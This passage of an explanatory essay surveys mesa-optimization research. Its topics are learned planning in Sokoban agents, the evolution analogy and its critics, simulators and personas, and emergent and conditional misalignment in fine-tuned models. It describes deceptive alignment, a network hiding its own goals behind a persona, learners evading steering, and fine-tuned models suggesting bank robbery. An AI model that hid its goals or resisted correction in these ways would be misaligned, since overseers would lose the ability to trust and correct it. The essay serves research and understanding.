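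The evidence from Sokoban is more detailed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its results as the first mechanistic evidence that an agent trained without a built-in planner can learn to plan. The agent's planning emerged during training together with an ability to benefit from extra thinking time. An earlier study of the same type of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. This is compatible with the competition between path segments that Taufeeque and colleagues later described, in which the network compares parts of plans rather than complete plans.

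This network does not build another optimizer during play. Only the path changes, and a path is a list of moves. Gradient descent fixed the weights that extend a path by one square, so they are the same in every puzzle. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. They found the same kind of planning machinery in four other networks they had trained separately.

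*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes such findings as task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. A plan that a language model writes out is poor evidence of an internal planner. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on board games. In one case, the model's reasoning counted two Os and one empty square on a board that had one O and six empty squares, yet the model still chose an optimal move. The study takes this as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching over an accurate internal board.

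As of December 2026, no published study has found two nested learned optimizers in one trained network. Finding them would require identifying a component that selects another component's objective or settings at runtime, and showing that the second component then searches. Changing the first component's choice should also change what the second searches for. The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that large models lack nested optimizers, because researchers understand few networks in this much detail. One of those few, the Sokoban network, has 1.29 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as TINT.

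### Accidental emergence and deliberate creation

A mesa-mesa-optimizer of any sophistication seems very unlikely to arise by accident within a single forward pass of a transformer, because there are too few sequential steps and gradient descent can supply most useful routines directly. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* imagines a network running a crude virtual machine that contains another optimizer, and also considers this incredibly unlikely. The chance is higher for recurrent networks with large memories that work for a long time on unfamiliar tasks, though still low for current designs. Nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability.

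A model can also deliberately create an optimizer outside its own network. According to the post, this would most likely happen through people giving a model lasting resources, such as the ability to write and run programs. Language models now routinely write and run programs. An agent asked to build a spam filter may write a script that trains a classifier by gradient descent, and that script is an optimizer the agent chose. It is less certain whether this adds a level below a *mesa-optimizer*, because, as Taufeeque and colleagues note, researchers have not settled whether such agents internally optimize for a goal. Either way, a trained system is selecting another optimizer's objective, which is the practical problem for safety.

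This case is much more likely than the hidden one but easier to inspect. The objective appears in the script, so people or other programs can check whether it matches the task before the script runs. The trained product may still have learned something else, as with any other trained system.

One commenter on the post argued that solutions to inner alignment should be "hereditary". A model would have a technique for creating further optimizers that aligns each one with the base objective and also teaches it the technique. Aligning each optimizer with the base objective rather than its parent's matters because copying errors accumulate. If 95% of copies are faithful, an objective has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Checking each generation against the base objective would let someone catch an error before the next generation inherited it.

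According to one reply, a model with the right objective might still optimize badly and create a misaligned successor by mistake, most likely in the middle of training. This is another case of the forwarding problem, since teaching a model a technique does not ensure that it will apply the technique correctly. When a model writes its successors as code, people can keep the original objective outside the chain and test every generation against it, but they have no comparable way to test an optimizer that forms and disappears inside the activations.

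## Evolution, human brains and the AI that humans build

Humans are the best-known case of a learned optimizer that builds other optimizers on purpose. Natural selection produced human brains that learn and plan, and some people now train AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues used the step from natural selection to brains to explain mesa-optimization. It is less obvious that the step from people to AI is of the same kind.

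| Level | What it searches | Signal | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Natural selection | Genomes | Reproductive success compared with others | Once a generation, or about every 20 years |
| 1. Learning within a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Innate rewards and errors of prediction | Probably at least twice a second |
| 2. A person's planning | Plans, including designs for AI | The goals that person has learned | At each decision |
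| 3. AI training | Weights of a network | A loss or reward that developers chose | At each training step, usually within seconds |

A trained AI that is also an optimizer adds a fourth level. Biologists summarize what natural selection favours as *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps relatives have, with more weight on closer relatives.

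### Evolution as a base optimizer

In the 2019 paper's analogy, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Most organisms are not optimizers. Plants follow simple heuristics that natural selection has tuned, while an animal with a nervous system can work out what to do in the situation it faces. Humans can therefore do things without precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. They can also do things that lower their fitness, such as deciding not to have children.

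Contraception is the usual example. Natural selection favoured people who desired sex when sex reliably led to offspring. Once people could prevent pregnancy, they still desired sex but avoided having children. They also show little interest in new ways to raise their fitness. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

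This argument is older than the term "mesa-optimizer". In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave humans any motive besides fitness, and pointed out that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Hubinger and colleagues add that pursuing fitness would take a lot of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas pain teaches it to avoid the injury without that calculation. Fitness would also take a lot of information to specify, because nothing that early humans could see or hear revealed the existence of DNA. Their genome would have had to supply the concept, whereas food and injury affect the senses directly.

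A footnote in the paper calls this an "evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny, but also "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof shows that selecting for one thing can produce an optimizer that pursues another, but not how often this happens or whether gradient descent does it.

Evolution may produce optimizers more readily than gradient descent does. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this favours compact designs, such as a general learner with a few built-in rewards. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks this pressure. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, adds that optimization requires loops. A single mutation can create a physical structure that acts repeatedly, but a transformer uses each weight once per forward pass and would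 have to learn every round of the loop separately. This argument is weaker for recurrent networks and for language models that write out their reasoning, because both reuse their weights at every step.

### What would count as success for evolution

Some critics deny that humans have failed by evolution's standard. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not its target. Selection gave people a set of drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and they still have them.

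*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that natural selection spreads traits, not molecules. An animal could easily make extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not help its traits spread. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so by this standard they are at least partly aligned. Nate Soares argues the other way in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He thinks most people care deeply about their children, but doubts that they fundamentally care whether their children have genomes.

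The history of selection cannot settle whether success in a case like Soares's would mean copying traits or copying DNA, because the two have always gone together, just as doors and red things did in the training mazes. But the argument from contraception does not depend on the answer, since a couple who could raise two more children and prefer not to will usually pass on fewer copies of both. One respondent to Sotala accepts that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. The analogy seems right for the modest claim that what motivates evolved creatures can differ from what selection favors.

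### Steered optimizers

Byrnes thinks the two-level account of 2019 describes only one way to get a misaligned optimizer. In a *steered optimizer*, people write the inner learning algorithm themselves, and an outer layer sends it rewards or other signals while it runs. His comparison of the two cases comes to roughly this:

| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and changes it | Sends signals to the inner algorithm as it runs |
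| Inner layer | Whatever the search finds | A learner and planner that people wrote |
| Can people understand the inner layer? | Not without special tools | At first, but less as it learns |
| Inner objective | May not exist, and is unknown by default if it does | Forms from the signals, but is unknown by default at any given time |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | Perhaps only one |

A programmer can't write a goal such as making paperclips directly into the code of a learner that builds its concepts from experience, because the learner starts with no concepts that the code could refer to. The programmer has to wait until the learner has formed the concept of a paperclip, and then steer it towards making them with rewards. Here, inner alignment means agreement between the goals the learner forms and the formula that produces the rewards. Byrnes also uses "optimizer" more loosely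 than the 2019 paper. A steered optimizer needs to plan towards goals only some of the time, and its goals may be inconsistent.

Steering can fail because the learner anticipates it. People who refuse to try a drug for fear of addiction know that it would give them a new goal, and they avoid it because of the goals they have now. A deceptively aligned optimizer also acts to protect its current goals, but it has to score well to do so. A steered optimizer can instead avoid the situation that would trigger the steering signal.

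The human brain fits both columns of the table. Evolution searched over brain designs, and in each brain a largely innate system steers a learner. An article in the magazine *Asterisk* describes Byrnes's model of this arrangement. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes little with experience and supplies rewards. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, builds a model of the world and plans. Rewards given directly for survival and reproduction would arrive too late, since an animal that has died or failed to mate can gain little from learning. Evolution instead produced rewards for food, warmth, play and company.

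This raises the problem of how fixed circuits can respond to learned ideas. A person who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels shame, although no innate circuit represents scientists. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem, and so connect new concepts to instincts. A 2023 study of mice gives the model some indirect support. It found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the detailed instructions produced by evolution are located there. However, *Asterisk* calls the theory's details far from validated.

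Songbirds show how complicated an innate signal can be. When a young bird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song it has memorized from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Because the reward depends on something the bird has learned as well as on the sound it makes, the objective at level 1 is harder to write down as a fixed function of the outside world.

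### Two gaps called inner alignment

For humans, "inner alignment" can refer to the gap between fitness and innate reward (levels 0 and 1) or to the gap between innate reward and learned goals (levels 1 and 2). If the prefrontal cortex is a separate learner trained by dopamine, there would be a third gap.

Either gap can occur without the other. Someone who eats too much ice cream is acting in line with the innate reward for sweetness, but that reward no longer tracks fitness as well as it did when sugar was scarce. Someone who turns down cocaine is giving up a large innate reward for other goals, and probably improving their fitness by doing so. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives a more extreme example. Most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it also killed a member of their family. Byrnes suggests that hedonism may be the nearest human equivalent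 of full alignment with innate reward. A perfect hedonist would have closed the second gap, but might leave fewer descendants than people who had not.

Contraception can involve either gap. A couple who enjoy sex and have never much wanted children are following their innate rewards, which no longer match fitness. A student who longs for a baby but takes the pill to finish a degree is acting on a learned goal against an innate drive. Both choices may have the same effect on fitness, so birth rates alone cannot show which gap is responsible.

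### Pope's objection

Soares has used evolution to argue that AI development may include a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humans advanced so suddenly because, until then, almost everything an organism learned had been lost when it died.

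If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives this way, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it does through evolution. The estimate is crude because it treats all updates as equally useful, although Pope thinks a brain's updates are probably better than evolution's. Even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a hundred, knowledge would still accumulate about 1,000 times faster through culture.

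AI developers use most of their computation to train one large model, not billions of small learners that they then delete. Pope cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. To repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build an obvious inner optimizer with an objective that ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

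Pope also rejects the idea that natural selection trained humans in an ancestral environment and then deployed them in a modern one. Modern people never lived in the ancestral environment. Each brain learns from the rewards it gets in its own lifetime, so a modern human is a new training run on different data. The red-door agent, by contrast, kept the same weights when it moved to new mazes.

This objection is right about learned goals, because level 1 starts afresh in every person. It is weaker against the first gap, because the environment has changed at level 0. Natural selection continues, but it shaped the innate rewards mostly in older environments, and those rewards now operate in a world with ice cream and contraceptives.

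Pope also argues that evolution never had a chance to make humans care about fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so people could not differ in how strongly they valued it, and selection needs differences to act on. This explains well why humans lack that particular goal. But early humans did understand what grandchildren were. One critic has pointed out that a strong desire to have as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness better than the mixture of drives people have, and evolution did not produce that desire either.

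Pope relies little on evolution when thinking about how training shapes values. He once gave it roughly 4% of the weight in his evidence, compared with 60% for learning within human lifetimes, and has since shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

### A designer who leaves

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI development to support detailed predictions. He replaces the analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She has no way to make fitness their explicit goal, so she gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. She tests them in Africa, sees that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that people take to change their own appetites.

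Ev's humans created the conditions that her tests had missed. Byrnes attributes this to their ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Each round gives them options that were absent when Ev tested their drives. Experiments correct false beliefs in any environment, but nothing comparable corrects a drive that no longer has the effect its designer intended. This partly answers Pope's point about training runs, because although modern humans do learn afresh, they do so in a world that earlier generations built and Ev never tested.

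The story also changes how the gap between fitness and innate reward is classified. When natural selection is the base optimizer, the gap is inner misalignment. Ev, however, is a designer with a purpose who wrote the rewards herself, so in her case the gap is outer misalignment. Developers who write a reward function for a brain-like AI would be in her position.

But they would not have to leave for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a large difference, and *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes from his story that the danger depends on how closely people supervise a learning process, not on whether it has generations. Pope and Beren Millidge are optimistic because people can have firm preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, such as making a super-plague. An AI that has learned those preferences could apply them to abilities it gains later, and ask when it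 is unsure. Byrnes doubts that a motive to be helpful or obedient would survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options.

This disagreement is partly about how independently AI can make discoveries. A commenter on Pope's post said that language models basically lacked the open-ended learning of humans and of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that improves for as long as it trains. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but it has since proved several. These proofs make his scenario more pressing, although a model can find a proof without any lasting change to its weights.

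### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that most people care about proxies, such as love, friendship and children, and not about genetic fitness in any deep sense. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but is not.

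*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that broad analogies may have been useful in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained AI systems behave in new situations, and this direct evidence matters far more. The essay compares this to estimating a war's casualties, where past wars are a sensible guide beforehand but much less important than direct reports once the war is under way. It adds that evolution produces a genome, while AI training produces something more like an individual brain. Fixing an adult's goals through the genome would be like fixing an AI's goals through only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

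Paul Christiano suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because breeders choose what to select for. He expected that breeding humans for friendliness and obedience would work across the current range of human behaviour, and perhaps well beyond it under careful supervision. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that selection controls only what the selector can detect. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Developers may similarly select for good behaviour in tests while missing traits that the tests do not reveal. Even deliberate breeding has side effects, such as pugs' breathing problems.

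The reply was that neural networks tend to learn simple programs, rather than a random one from all those that would pass, so what matters is whether the simplest program that fits the training data is the one developers want. The argument is then about inductive biases and training data, and evolution contributes little to it. Pope had already taken a similar position in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, where he rejected both the use of human history as evidence for a sharp left turn and attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

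The analogy still has one advantage over experiments with small networks. A sceptic can dismiss the CoinRun agent as too simple to understand what its designers wanted, but many people understand evolutionary theory well, and this has not made them want more children.

### From people to AI

All these arguments compare AI training with evolution or with human learning. But evolution also produced the humans who design AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes argues that engineers will take evolution's place in designing learning algorithms. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an automated search over body plans. He expects the same of learning algorithms because they rest on a few general principles and take a lot of computation to run, which makes them better suited to human design than to automated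 search. In his preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code for training a network, a lifetime's learning to the training, and an adult to the trained network.

This fits current practice quite well, since people designed the transformer architecture and the training methods, but it fits less well where training has itself produced learning methods. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 in a sense learned within a single pass through its layers, but doubted that such learning would be enough for general intelligence. Language models now do long and difficult tasks with fixed weights, so this exception looks more important than it did in 2021.

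Mesa-optimization is therefore a poor description of the step from people to AI. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves the score, without predicting what the result will do. Developers choose a design because of what they expect it to do, and they can test the result or abandon it. Hubinger and colleagues say they generally have a simple algorithm in mind as the base optimizer, not an intelligent agent that chooses to create another, though some of their points apply to both. The step is closer to delegation, and if the developers choose the wrong training objective, the failure is outer misalignment. Mesa-optimization can then occur between the training process and the trained AI.

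Suppose a company trains an AI to design contraceptives and rewards it according to a laboratory test. If the AI finds a drug that is safe, effective and popular, it has done what the company wanted, and many people will have fewer children. If it finds a drug that passes the test but does not prevent pregnancy, the reward was wrong and outer alignment has failed, even though more births may follow. In an end-to-end comparison between natural selection and the AI, the first result would count as a failure and the second as a success, which is the opposite of what anyone judging the AI's alignment would conclude.

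The AI therefore has no obligation to serve evolution's objective. Natural selection has no intentions to respect, and a process does not gain authority over something by causing it. Human motives do differ from fitness, but making AI safe does not involve closing that gap. Developers care about the later gaps because they want the AI to serve human purposes, though this leaves open which human purposes it should defer to.

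Natural selection might still act on AI systems directly. If companies and armies keep copying whichever systems give them an advantage, deceptive or power-seeking systems could spread even if nobody wants those traits. Such selection can be very hard to resist. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out, for example, that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. *The Selfish Machine* calls it plausible that any aliens who evolved would share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, but notes that optimists expect AI to be different because humans create it.

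Boudry gives a reason for this optimism in *What Does AI Want?*. A gene has "interests" in the sense that its effects change how common it will be in later generations, but a deployed language model does not spread by deceiving someone. This argument is convincing for a single conversation but less so over several generations of products, because developers tend to reuse the training methods behind their most successful models, and a trait that attracts users could persist that way. Such a process would add a new outer level to the chain, with commercial or military success as its signal and no connection to the fitness of human genes.

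## Characters simulated by language models

Given a description in a prompt, a language model can produce a character who plans as purposefully as a human, though a human's goals come from years of learning in that person's own brain. Pretraining rewarded the network only for predicting text, so the character's goals may appear nowhere in the loss function. This raises the question of whether such a character adds a level of optimization below the network.

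*Simulators* (janus, 2022) distinguishes a language model, which it calls a *simulator*, from the people and things that appear in its text, which it calls *simulacra*. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking a test, though people attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to physics.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) prefer the term "role play" and compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and finally asks what the object was. If the user has the chatbot generate that last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a prompt leaves many characters possible, and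 each new sentence narrows the range. A model that writes hidden notes can avoid changing its answer by recording its choice, and it could record a character's plans in the same way.

### A dishonest car dealer

In another of their examples, someone prompts a base model (one trained only to predict text) to sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model has to deceive A about the age and B about the mileage. The dealer's lies therefore depend on what each buyer knows, as they would if a real dealer were trying to make money.

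| Process | What it chooses | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The network's weights | Accurate prediction of the training text |
| The network | A probability for each possible next token | What is likely to come next, if training has worked |
| The dealer | Claims and offers | The highest price the buyer will pay |

The network's criterion and the dealer's can favor different outputs. Suppose that dealers in the training text, facing a buyer like A, lie about the car's age 80% of the time and otherwise tell the truth. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what the dealer said. A network that gives the lie a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. The average loss rises to 0.93 if the network gives the lie a probability of 0.99, as if every dealer always chose the more profitable statement, and to 3.69 if it gives the truth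 a probability of 0.99. Training therefore penalizes a network for simulating dealers who are either more ruthless or more honest than those in its data.

*Simulators* uses the term *prediction orthogonality thesis* for the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any level of competence up to its own. As with the transformers trained on number sequences, pretraining also does not reward the network for influencing later text, for instance by steering a conversation towards a sale.

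### The dealer and the 2019 definitions

Predicting a good planner may still require planning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model cannot predict agents like humans well without some optimization. For example, a language model continuing the record of a chess game might run a real search using a character's goal, looking ahead as the chess engine Leela does and ranking moves by whether they help White to win.

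But the network's mesa-objective, if it has one, is to predict accurately rather than to achieve the character's goal, which is one of the facts the network uses to predict. The network's outputs do not have to follow this search. Suppose the search finds a winning move that most beginners overlook. If the prompt describes White as a beginner, an accurate predictor gives most of the probability to other moves. If the prompt describes a grandmaster, the probability shifts to the winning move. Both players want to win, so the difference in predictions cannot come from their goal.

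The network also did not select the dealer's objective as a means to its own. The person who wrote the prompt supplied most of that objective, and the network inferred the rest from how such people talk. The 2019 paper's warning against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent inside the network applies here too. The dealer is therefore not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, and for the same reason he is not a mesa-mesa-optimizer.

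*Conditioning Predictive Models* says in a footnote that the original definitions of inner and outer alignment do not really apply to predictive models. It uses "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a true predictor and "outer alignment" for the problem of getting that predictor to predict something desirable. *Simulators* also lists aligning simulators and aligning simulacra as separate problems.

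A predictor could also add a genuine level of optimization by searching for an algorithm that helps it predict and running one with a bad objective. This is the forwarding problem again, and it is harder for a predictor than for an aligned agent, because a pure predictor has no preferences about what its computations lead to and so lacks the motive an aligned agent would have not to build something misaligned.

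### Harm from an accurate predictor

A perfectly inner-aligned predictor can produce a harmful character when that character is the right prediction. Suppose researchers ask a model to continue a document that claims to solve the alignment problem and carries this year's date. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of writing such a document this year, and a deceptive AI had a three-in-a-million chance, the predictor should assign a 75% probability to the AI having written it. It should then usually continue the document as the deceptive AI would. Making the model more accurate does not help. A prompt that makes a human author more likely might help, which is why Hubinger and colleagues want to use such models to predict people rather than AI systems.

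One can object that it hardly matters whose goal it is. *Simulators* cites the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, which argues that a model's outputs can be as deadly as an agent's even if the model does not care about their consequences. Shanahan and colleagues add that someone swindled out of real money will not be consoled to hear that the swindler was only a role. On this view, the process to worry about is whichever one steers the output, which in the car sale is the dealer.

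This is correct about the harm, and the dealer's goal is also the best guide to what he will say next. But a network that predicts the dealer's words may behave differently from one that itself wants to sell the car when the scene changes. If the next line brings in a police officer with a warrant, the predictor would describe the arrest as readily as it described the sale, while a network that wanted the sale would have a reason to avoid that ending. The two also need different fixes. A new prompt gets rid of the dealer, but it would only give a network that wanted the sale a new role in which to pursue it.

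### Selecting one character

Companies usually choose a model's character through training rather than leaving the choice to the prompt. After pretraining, they train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant, rewarding the replies they prefer. This stage is called *post-training*. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how they and others at Anthropic think about the result. In their view, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what the AI system does.

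In the strictest version of this idea, training examples act as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character and the examples $D$ consist of prompts $x_i$ with replies $y_i$, then

$$P(c \mid D) \ \propto\ P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that a careful assistant gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of dangerous advice, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. Marks and colleagues think that describing post-training only as this kind of updating is somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches some new things.

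Some of the Assistant's apparent goals come from the characters the model can simulate. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training very probably did not reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

Post-training changes the answer to the question about levels. The dealer's goal came from a prompt, but gradient descent now scores the Assistant's replies and keeps whatever changes to the character raise the score. Different characters could earn the same score, such as one that is honest because it cares about users and one that is honest because it expects someone to check. The Assistant's goals therefore matter for inner alignment in a way that the dealer's did not, because a training process selected them and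 could have selected others. It also becomes harder to distinguish a network that predicts a character from one that pursues the character's goals. With a single character to play, the two will usually give the same reply, except where the character would make a mistake. (The character may also drift if the system keeps learning after deployment.)

### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that training selects among existing characters is an unexpected effect of fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects.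 A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most, and tested the effect of artificially strengthening each one. Ten features had the greatest influence on misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm.

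The natural explanation is that a bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on the advice strengthens that character, who also does other bad things. Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries very little information about how to be malicious, which suggests that the model already had the character available.

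The search was biased towards this conclusion because the researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, which made it poorly suited to finding concepts that fine-tuning had created. Still, the steering results are hard to explain unless features from before fine-tuning cause much of the behavior. The fine-tuning was also brief, and longer training might create more new features.

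After 35 short training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that similar repairs can leave the bad character in place in some contexts. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem.

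Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the request so that giving the bad reply no longer reflects badly on the speaker. If the user asks for insecure code, providing it is ordinary obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Inoculation prompting prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

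Post-training may therefore teach a model which character to play in each context, rather than a single character for all contexts. Tests that never include the relevant context cannot distinguish a reformed Assistant from one that would switch to another character in that context. The red-door mazes had the same weakness, since every training maze was consistent with two objectives.

### Training a character on purpose

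In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for deliberately shaping an assistant's character. They worked with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model wrote replies following these statements, as instructed, and the small model learned to prefer those replies to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

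To measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves, the researchers had each model silently choose one of two traits to express in a reply, and a second model guessed which trait it had chosen. Repeating this over about 150 traits gave a ranking of the traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character, so three different networks came to express much the same character.

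They also tested how well the characters held up. The original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then had to reply to "Tell me more". A classifier that tried to recognize the character from this second reply scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, out of a maximum of 1. The scores for versions trained without the self-written material were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The trained characters also held up better than characters set up by a prompt when the models were told to stop role-playing.

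This is good evidence that training can make a character the default. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the classifier relied mostly on manner and the models did not have to plan anything. A sarcastic assistant and a loving one could have the same goal. The tests also did not cover the kind of contextual trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Goals of the network itself

All of this assumes that the network still simulates a character after post-training. Reinforcement learning could instead turn the network into an agent that has its own goals and plays the Assistant to hide them. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning have no characters to simulate, so goal-directed behaviour does not require one.

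*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways this might happen. In the first, the network begins by predicting a helpful agent, which requires planning machinery. Training then rewards only this agent's behaviour, so gradient descent can discard the rest of the prediction and connect the planning machinery directly to the output. In the second, the character that developers want is complicated to specify. A network with a simple goal that works out what will earn reward might be simpler, so training might favour it.

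A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its pretrained predictions. If $p_0(y)$ is the pretrained probability of a reply $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$p^*(y) \ \propto\ p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This formula has the form of updating a prediction on evidence, which fits the idea of selecting a character. Suppose a reply with a pretrained probability of 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. With $\beta = 1$ the reply's probability rises to about 0.23, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 0.999, and pretraining hardly matters. The formula also describes only the outputs, so a network with its own goals could produce the same probabilities in training.

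Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the network and the Assistant. At one end, the network has no goals and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. In between, the network might contain a simple router that switches between characters. If training rewards keeping users engaged, the router could learn to change character whenever a user seems bored, even though no character cares about engagement. The router is the arrangement in which a character most clearly adds a level. If it compares characters rather than following a fixed rule, it would meet Hubinger's test for a further optimizer, because a learned process would be choosing among goal-directed characters by its own criterion.

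Existing observations do not settle whether the network has goals of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. A network pursuing its own goals in every context would be less likely to do this. Another test gave some evidence for such goals. A user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if it landed tails, and the model had to complete the user's report of the toss. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, it systematically favoured the outcome it preferred, while the pretrained model was close to even. The preference affected text outside the Assistant's own lines, but this could be either because the network has a goal or because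 the Assistant's traits influence how the model simulates other characters.

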